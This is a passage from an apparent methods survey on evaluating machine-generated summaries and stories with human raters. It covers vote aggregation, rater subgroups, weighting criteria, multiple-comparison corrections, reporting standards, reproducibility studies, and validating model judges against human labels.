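*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on human labelling, notes that the votes discarded by majority voting can come mostly from minority groups, particularly on subjective questions such as whether a text is offensive. Majority votes can also make agreement look higher. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three people than with the three individually, so high agreement with a majority vote doesn't mean high agreement with a typical reader.

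A majority vote can remove careless mistakes when a question has a right answer. For preferences, it is better to count every vote and to average the votes for each article only when testing for significance.

### Why average ratings can mislead

Averages of ratings keep more information than majority votes, but they rely on assumptions about how people use numbers. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examines these assumptions using utility theory, which economists use to describe how much people value different outcomes.

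Averaging assumes, for instance, that a point is worth the same to everyone. Suppose the 53 raters who prefer A had given it 4 out of 5 and B 3, while the 47 who prefer B had given it 5 and A 3. B would win with an average of 3.94 to A's 3.53, even though most raters prefer A. That result is sensible if B's supporters really do feel twice as strongly, but mistaken if they just use more of the scale. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

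Rounding can also reverse a preference, even for one person. Suppose a rater's exact scores are 3.9 and 3.9 for A's two summaries, and 3.1 and 4.1 for B's. The rater prefers A's on average, by 3.9 to 3.6. If the form accepts only whole numbers and the rater rounds up, A gets 4 and 4, B gets 4 and 5, and B wins. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, but the averages of good systems usually are that close.

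They recommend a continuous scale, with examples of the best and worst possible output so that raters use the same end points. Such examples are hard to find for open-ended tasks such as story writing, so for those tasks they propose having each rater read several outputs from every system and then estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that one system writes better than another.

Researchers tested the new method with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected five results: each larger model should beat the next smaller one, human writers should beat the smallest model, and human writers should tie with the largest. The new method produced all five results, while ratings from 1 to 5 produced only two.

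This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the three differences between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The third failure was that raters scored the largest model above the human writers. The researchers expected a tie because Clark and colleagues' crowdworkers could not tell human and GPT-3 texts apart, but people may still prefer one to the other. The experiment suggests that ratings were less sensitive than direct comparisons of systems, but it doesn't show that they reversed a true preference.

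Neither a win rate nor a Bradley-Terry strength shows how bad a system's losses were. If A writes slightly better summaries than B on 53 articles and dangerously wrong ones on the other 47, A has the higher win rate, but most people would choose B.

### Raters with different tastes

A result close to 50% can mean that people have little preference or that they have strong but opposite ones. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared summaries by freelance writers with those of Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Both kinds averaged just over 50 words. They had reason to suspect strong but opposite preferences because the writers paraphrased more, while the model copied more phrases from the article.

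Six raters judged the same 100 pairs of summaries. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.32 on which summary contained more facts but only 0.07 on which was better overall. Taken together, the raters chose the writers' summaries and the model's about equally often, but individual raters differed in which they favoured. One had written summaries for the study in a paraphrasing style, yet chose the model's summaries 57% of the time.

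Zhang and colleagues conclude that the result depends on each rater's taste in style. The higher agreement on facts supports this, since it suggests that the raters were reading the texts. But the researchers had rejected candidates who disagreed with them on test questions about facts, which would raise agreement on that question alone. And someone with no preference could reach 57 out of 100 by chance. The study is good evidence that the raters had no shared favourite, but weaker evidence that each rater had a stable preference.

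An overall win rate can hide differences between groups of raters. Suppose 50 of the 100 raters were commuters, 38 of whom preferred summarizer A, and 50 were journalists, 15 of whom preferred A. A's win rate is 53% overall, but 76% among commuters and 30% among journalists, so B is the better choice for journalists.

A single ranking can't show that people are split into groups with opposing preferences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of people ranking six models. In the first group, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In the second, people have ten different rankings. Every pair of models gets the same result in both groups, so Bradley-Terry gives both the same order, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. Everyone in the second group has one of those three as their favourite,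 but 40% of people in the first group like those three least.

Different groups of people can rank the same models differently. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over.

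Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, found even larger differences between languages on Arena. They argue partly from the fact that most votes cancel out, because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models, but this is poor evidence of separate camps. In the invented data, 94 of the 100 votes on A and B cancel out, and they would even if every rater were almost indifferent. A better argument is that separate rankings for each language fitted the votes much more closely than one global ranking did. However, they apparently measured the fit on the same votes they had used to build the rankings. Some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, so part of the improvement probably comes from fitting noise.

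Small groups often look different by chance. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), the age groups with the most unusual rankings each had fewer than 200 evaluations, and the larger groups had broadly similar rankings. With 50 raters in each of two groups, the win rates must differ by about 20 percentage points to be significantly different.

Researchers should report each group's results separately when they chose the groups in advance, each group has enough raters, and the difference could change which system someone should use. They should test the difference between groups directly, because a preference may be significant among commuters but not among journalists only because there were fewer journalists. If nobody recorded the raters' backgrounds, researchers can group raters by how they voted, much as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does for labels on subjective questions. They should then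 check these groups on new judgements, because a clustering program will usually find groups even when they don't reflect real differences.

### Combining four criteria

Researchers who ask about relevance, fluency, factual accuracy and coverage separately may get a different winner for each. Suppose raters also judged whether each system's 100 summaries were acceptable on each criterion.

| Acceptable summaries | A | B | C |
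|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 80% | 92% | 85% |
| Coverage | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Relevance | 85% | 74% | 62% |
| Fluency | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| Average with equal weights | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| Average with accuracy as half | 82% | 85% | 82% |

Publishing the four results separately is the safest choice, because readers can decide for themselves which criteria matter. The study then has no single winner, which is accurate because no system was best on every criterion.

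The winner under a weighted average depends on the weights. A leads when all four criteria count equally, but B overtakes it once accuracy counts for more than about 31%, if the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally. Publishing this threshold is more useful than defending one set of weights, because readers then only have to decide whether accuracy deserves more than that.

Equal weights are common but rarely chosen for a reason. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, had crowdworkers score summaries from 1 to 5 for factuality, informativeness and fluency, and averaged the three scores. One version of their method averaged 4.57 and the ordinary system 4.56. Their version scored higher on informativeness (4.31 against 4.19) but lower on factuality (4.74 against 4.79), which the method was meant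 to improve. Giving factuality half the weight would put the ordinary system just ahead. With 50 articles, differences this small are probably noise.

Rescaling the criteria to have the same spread also changes their weights. Fluency varies by only 7 points across the three systems and relevance by 23, so rescaling would make a small lead in fluency count as much as a large lead in relevance.

The third option is to make accuracy a condition. If at least 90% of a system's summaries must be accurate, only B qualifies, and its weaker relevance no longer matters. This suits medical or legal texts, where good style can't make up for a wrong dose or date. However, a tiny difference near the threshold can determine whether a system qualifies. B's 92% has a 95% interval from about 85% to 96%, so its true rate may be below 90%. Applying the condition to each summary instead, by checking accuracy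 before raters choose, avoids excluding a whole system for narrowly missing the threshold.

Whoever will use the results should choose the weights or the condition before the study. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would instead let the raters do the weighing by also asking them for an overall preference.

### Twelve chances of a false positive

Three systems form three pairs, and testing each pair on four criteria takes 12 tests. If the systems were equally good on all four criteria and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

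The tests aren't independent, since A appears in two of the three pairs and raters who like a summary's style may score it higher on every criterion. This usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive below 46%, but it makes false positives more likely to occur together. A system could appear to win on three criteria because one sample of articles happened to favor it.

Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 means each result needs a p-value below 0.0042. Holm's method, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used, gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

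Suppose the original 100 rankings had been for coverage, with separate rankings for the other three criteria. A's 67 to 33 win over C has a p-value of about 0.001 and passes. B's 63 to 37 win over C has a p-value of about 0.01, which would pass if coverage were the only criterion, but not as one of 12 tests.

Researchers can avoid much of this loss by choosing one main comparison before they collect the data, such as whether readers prefer A to B overall. That comparison needs no correction. They can still publish the other results if they present them as hypotheses for another study to test.

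## Reporting, repetition and the use of model judges

Other researchers can check or repeat a preference evaluation only if they know how it was run. Most published papers leave out much of this information.

### What papers report

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long or open-ended texts written by models. The papers came from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and the review checked whether each one gave any information on 20 points.

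| Point | Papers | Point | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% | Form or code that raters used | 28% |
| Number of texts | 85% | Earlier work behind the choice of qualities | 26% |
| Number of raters | 77% | Quality control | 22% |
| Raters' background | 71% | Limitations | 18% |
| Reasons for choosing the qualities | 52% | Number of texts behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% | Rules on who could take part | 14% |
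| Agreement between raters | 46% | Ethics review | 11% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% | Standard error, deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Method of settling disagreements | 30% | Filtering of poor judgements | 6% |
| Pay | 29% | Power analysis | 0% |

Half of the papers covered seven points or fewer, and only five covered more than 13. Not every point applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to cover 15 or 16. The counts in the table are also lenient, because even a brief mention of a point counted.

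Among the papers that gave their numbers, the median number of raters was three, which was also the most common, and the median number of texts was 170. If the same three people judge everything, ordinary significance tests often find false differences, as in Steen and Markert's simulations. Hardly any of the papers gave a measure of uncertainty, so readers can't tell which results have this problem.

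Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format (26% of papers), followed by pairwise comparisons (22%), rating scales with labelled points (22%) and plain numeric scales (21%). Only 3% of papers had raters rank outputs.

The percentages are approximate. Five people did the reading, and they measured their agreement on only five papers. For yes-or-no questions, this agreement is 81%, with a kappa of 0.51, in the methods section, but 73% and 0.54 in the sample paragraph that Mei and colleagues wrote to show others how to report a study. Even a paper about reporting can contain such a mismatch, so researchers should publish their data along with their summary of it.

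### A complete report in one paragraph

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the 2025 version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a more detailed guide to what to report. Its five parts cover the study's documents, the systems, the texts and raters, each criterion, and ethics. Among other things, researchers report the exact question raters answered, how the answers became scores, whether any raters knew the researchers, and how consistent each rater was when judging the same thing twice. The datasheet also calls for a power analysis in every study. Researchers should ideally fill in the form before the study, as part of a public registration of the plan. After that, they should leave the design alone and update the form only for unforeseen changes, such as losing a rater.

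The completed form is long and belongs in an appendix. The main text can cover the essentials in one paragraph, as in this report of an invented study:

> We compared two news summarizers, A and B, for British readers who have not read the article. One of us helped to develop A. Both systems received the same prompt, with a limit of 100 words, and we used the first output for each article. We drew 260 articles at random from those that one news site published in June 2026, after the release of both systems. We registered the design in advance. In a simulation, it had about 80% power to detect a true win rate of 60% at the 5% level. On Prolific, we recruited fluent English speakers living in the UK, none of whom we knew. They read the guidelines, practised on ten pairs of summaries and took a reading test. We paid £13 an hour, including for practice. Under a preset rule, we replaced four people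 who failed two of three attention checks. The final 60 raters (31 women, 29 men, aged 19 to 71) each judged five articles, four of their own and one shared with two other raters. They saw both summaries but not the article or the systems' names, and each system appeared equally often on the left. They answered the question "Which summary would you rather read?" and could also choose "no noticeable difference". Of the 300 judgements, 171 favoured A, 99 favoured B and 30 were ties. Counting ties as half wins, A's win rate was 62% (95% confidence interval 55% to 69%; p = 0.001). We used a t-test on the averages of 20 blocks of three raters, with no rater or article in more than one block. Alpha on the 20 shared articles was 0.21. Raters did not check facts, so the result shows only which summaries they preferred to read. Our university's ethics committee approved the study. The appendix contains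 the datasheet, prompts, system versions, guidelines and screenshots, and the online supplement contains every text, the anonymous votes and the analysis code.

Readers who prefer to exclude ties can calculate that A's win rate would then be 63%. They can also see that the 300 judgements came from 60 people and that the test accounted for this. Readers should also know about any stake the researchers have in a system, which none of Mei and colleagues' 20 points covers.

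### Looking for studies to repeat

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe their search for human evaluations to repeat as part of ReproHum, a project to find out what makes results repeatable. They began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded 61, including those that would have needed specialists such as doctors or more than $2,000 to pay raters.

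Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers had enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. In 59 of the 116, even the number of raters was unclear. The researchers wrote to each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Only 20 could provide enough detail to go further. The most common reason for not being able to help was that the author, usually a graduate student at the time, had moved on and the files were gone.

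While preparing to repeat six experiments, Belz and colleagues found errors and bugs in five of them, some serious enough to make the conclusions unsafe. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, especially since the researchers chose them for a balance of features and not at random. Readers could not have found most of these flaws from the papers, which left out the relevant details.

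The researchers then decided instead to correct and standardize each experiment before having it run twice, so that they could compare two new studies rather than one new study and a flawed original.

### How often the findings held

Later results from the project are more encouraging. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on experiments that partner laboratories repeated as closely as they could, most of them in two laboratories. They treat the order of each pair of systems as one finding and count how many findings came out the same way again. These are the results for six of the experiments:

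| What raters judged | Findings that held, first lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of continued texts | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Clarity of texts written from data | 12 of 15 | – |

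In total, 68 of 89 findings (76%) held, whereas guessing would confirm about half. Almost half of the findings come from the meeting summaries, and without them 81% held. These experiments may be more repeatable than most, since their authors had kept the details and agreed to share them.

The paraphrase study, whose results held completely when it was repeated, had 450 texts per system. The meeting-summary study had only ten per system and four raters, and its average scores changed much more than its ranking. The human-written summaries averaged 4.70 out of 5 in the original study, 4.60 in one repeat and 2.40 in the other. Even in the repeat that confirmed 18 of 21 findings, the averages for the six automatic systems fell from a range of 2.92 to 3.52 to a range of 1.53 to 2.68. A claim that one system beats another is therefore more likely to hold in a repeat than a claim that a system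 scores 3 out of 5.

In the study of continued texts, raters compared a new system with four others. Both laboratories confirmed that people preferred it to two of them, although in one case the lead was only a percentage point. The two findings that failed to repeat were ties. "Equally good" was the most common answer for those pairs in the original study, but the new raters chose it less often. Whether the study failed to repeat therefore depends partly on whether a tie counts as a finding. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser concluded in *ReproHum #0927-03*, one of the two repeats, that they could not reproduce the original results. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its raters or their individual answers.

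The study of fact-checking explanations gave opposite results in two laboratories. Raters ranked three explanations of each verdict by coverage, one a reference explanation and two written by models. In *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), which used 40 inputs, the reference explanation came first, as it had in the original study. In the other laboratory it came last. The original study had only three raters, so a few people's tastes could have decided the order. Both laboratories also had the original raters' answers, but neither could calculate the published averages from them, and their own results differed from each other. If the original researchers had published their code, anyone could have found the reason for these discrepancies.

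### When the human labels are wrong

Human evaluation has become less common as more researchers use model judges. Mei and colleagues estimate that 66% of the papers on long or open-ended text at the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics included a human evaluation, compared with 44% in 2025. These figures are rough because language models sorted the papers. About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read themselves used a model judge.

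Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which assumes that the people are right. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), using four public datasets in which people had labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source. They had four models, including GPT-4, judge 160 examples from each dataset with four different prompts, and averaged the answers into one verdict per example. When the verdict differed from the human label, two experts judged the example again without seeing the label or the models' verdict, then discussed any disagreements.

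| Dataset | Model verdict differed from label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39% | 17% |
| Dialogue | 34% | 21% |
| Fact verification | 18% | 8% |
| Paraphrases | 23% | 6% |

In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. A model wrote "She is the nominee in 2016", which was originally labeled inconsistent.

Across the four datasets, the models disagreed with 182 labels, and the experts found 84 of these labels (46%) to be wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two-thirds of the disputes. A confident disagreement is a good reason to recheck a label, but not to change it automatically.

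The experts were two of the paper's authors, and they reviewed only disputed examples, so they missed any mistake that the models and the original rater both made. Corrections could only raise the models' combined score, because the experts never reviewed a label that matched the models' combined judgment. Nahum and colleagues report that models performed up to 15% better on corrected labels. To avoid this bias, researchers should also have experts review a random sample of examples where the model and the label agree.

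### When a model can replace a rater

A fair test of a model judge is whether it agrees with people as well as another person would. Requiring perfect agreement is too strict, because people don't agree perfectly with each other.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared human judgments with those of recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three people and five models read facts about a chatbot user, such as that the user is a Java developer, and decided whether each fact should affect the answer to a question. The people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. The models agreed strongly with one another, but they called 20% to 40% more facts relevant than people did. Agreement among several models is therefore not evidence that they judge as people do.

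The comparison may slightly favour the human raters, because the researchers had used agreement in a pilot to assess the quality of raters' work. The raters were also judging on behalf of other users, who might have disagreed with them. Still, the study found a similar gap in judgements of whole answers. People considered personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated the personalized answers as better.

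Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a model can replace human raters. Suppose three people and a model have rated the same 100 summaries. The researchers set the first rater aside and measure how well that rater and the model each match the other two. They then do the same for the second and third raters. The model passes if, in at least half of these comparisons, it does about as well as the person it would replace. The test allows the model to do slightly worse because it costs less.

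A model that passes this test judges much like the raters on the panel, but those raters may be wrong. If they all miss the same errors, as Subbiah and colleagues' freelancers often did, a model that also misses them would pass, while one that catches them might fail. The test is more convincing when the raters are good at the task and, for matters of taste, when they resemble the intended readers.

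### Why a judge needs checking for each new use

A model judge that works well in one study may not work in another. *LLMs instead of human judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 20 evaluation tasks and found that agreement varied widely, depending on the property being judged, the human raters' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the texts.

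A model judge's accuracy depends on the criterion, because a judge that can recognise clumsy writing may still be poor at finding omissions. It also depends on the texts. Nahum and colleagues asked their models about factual consistency in all four datasets, but the models were right in 62% of disputes about dialogue and only 28% of those about paraphrases. Different judges can also err in opposite directions. In Schmidtová and colleagues' study of hotel advertisements, GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few.

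Researchers should also check the judge on the kind of systems they are comparing. A judge that can tell a broken summarizer from a good one may not be able to tell two good ones apart. It may also score one of them more leniently, for instance because it favors that system's style.

High overall agreement can hide this kind of bias. Suppose people would pass 70% of system A's summaries and 75% of system B's. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of each system's summaries but all its mistakes favour A, it would pass 80% of A's and 65% of B's, reversing the ranking. The check should therefore compare the judge's scores with people's separately for each system.

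### Correcting model judgements with a small human sample

A check on a random sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's results. Suppose a system has written 2,000 summaries and researchers want to know how many are free of factual errors. A model judges all of them, and careful human checkers judge 200 chosen at random. The corrected estimate is:

estimate = human result on the sample + (model result on all texts − model result on the sample)

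If human judges pass 70% of the sample while the model passes 80% of the sample and 82% of all the summaries, the estimate is 70 + (82 − 80) = 72%. The model's 82% has a standard error of less than a point but is about 10 points too high, and more model judgements would not reduce that 10-point error.

How much the model helps depends on how often it agrees with the people. With 200 human checks alone, the standard error is 3.2 points. If the model and the people disagree on 14% of the sample, the correction lowers it to about 2.6, about the same as with 300 human checks. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error rises to about 3.8, and the researchers would do better to ignore the model. They can reduce this risk by multiplying the part in brackets by a weight between 0 and 1, with a smaller weight for a less accurate judge.

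The same method works for preferences, but the gain is usually smaller. If two readers of the same article often choose different summaries, no model can predict both votes. The money is then better spent on more readers.

The summaries people check have to be chosen at random. If people check only those the model was unsure about, the correction will reflect difficult cases and not the whole set. Each system also needs its own sample, in case the model is more lenient towards one than another. The method corrects the model towards the human judgments, so careless checks would add errors to the result.

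### Whether people should remain the standard

Keeping people as the standard is easiest to justify when the claim is about what people like. A model's choice between two summaries is only a prediction of what readers would choose, and researchers can't know how good the prediction is without asking some readers. Model judges can also share mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues' five models did, so using several of them doesn't replace asking people. Mei and colleagues conclude that researchers should run and document human evaluations more carefully now that they also use these evaluations to test model judges.

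The case against checking model judges against human labels is that human judgements are often a poor standard, as the wrong labels in Nahum and colleagues' datasets show. The models that found those errors were also much weaker than those of 2026. If a new model finds errors that people overlook, comparing it with their labels will make it look worse than it is. The people who supplied the labels may also have asked a model for the answer.

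These objections are strongest for questions of fact, where a person's verdict on whether the source supports a statement can be wrong. When a model and a person disagree, someone should check the source passage to decide which is right. A model that is usually right when they disagree could do most of the checking, with people reviewing the disagreements and a random sample of the rest.

Preferences can't be checked against a source passage. If 60% of commuters would rather read system A's summaries and a model judge picks system B's, the judge is wrong about which summaries most commuters prefer, even if it gives excellent reasons for its choice.
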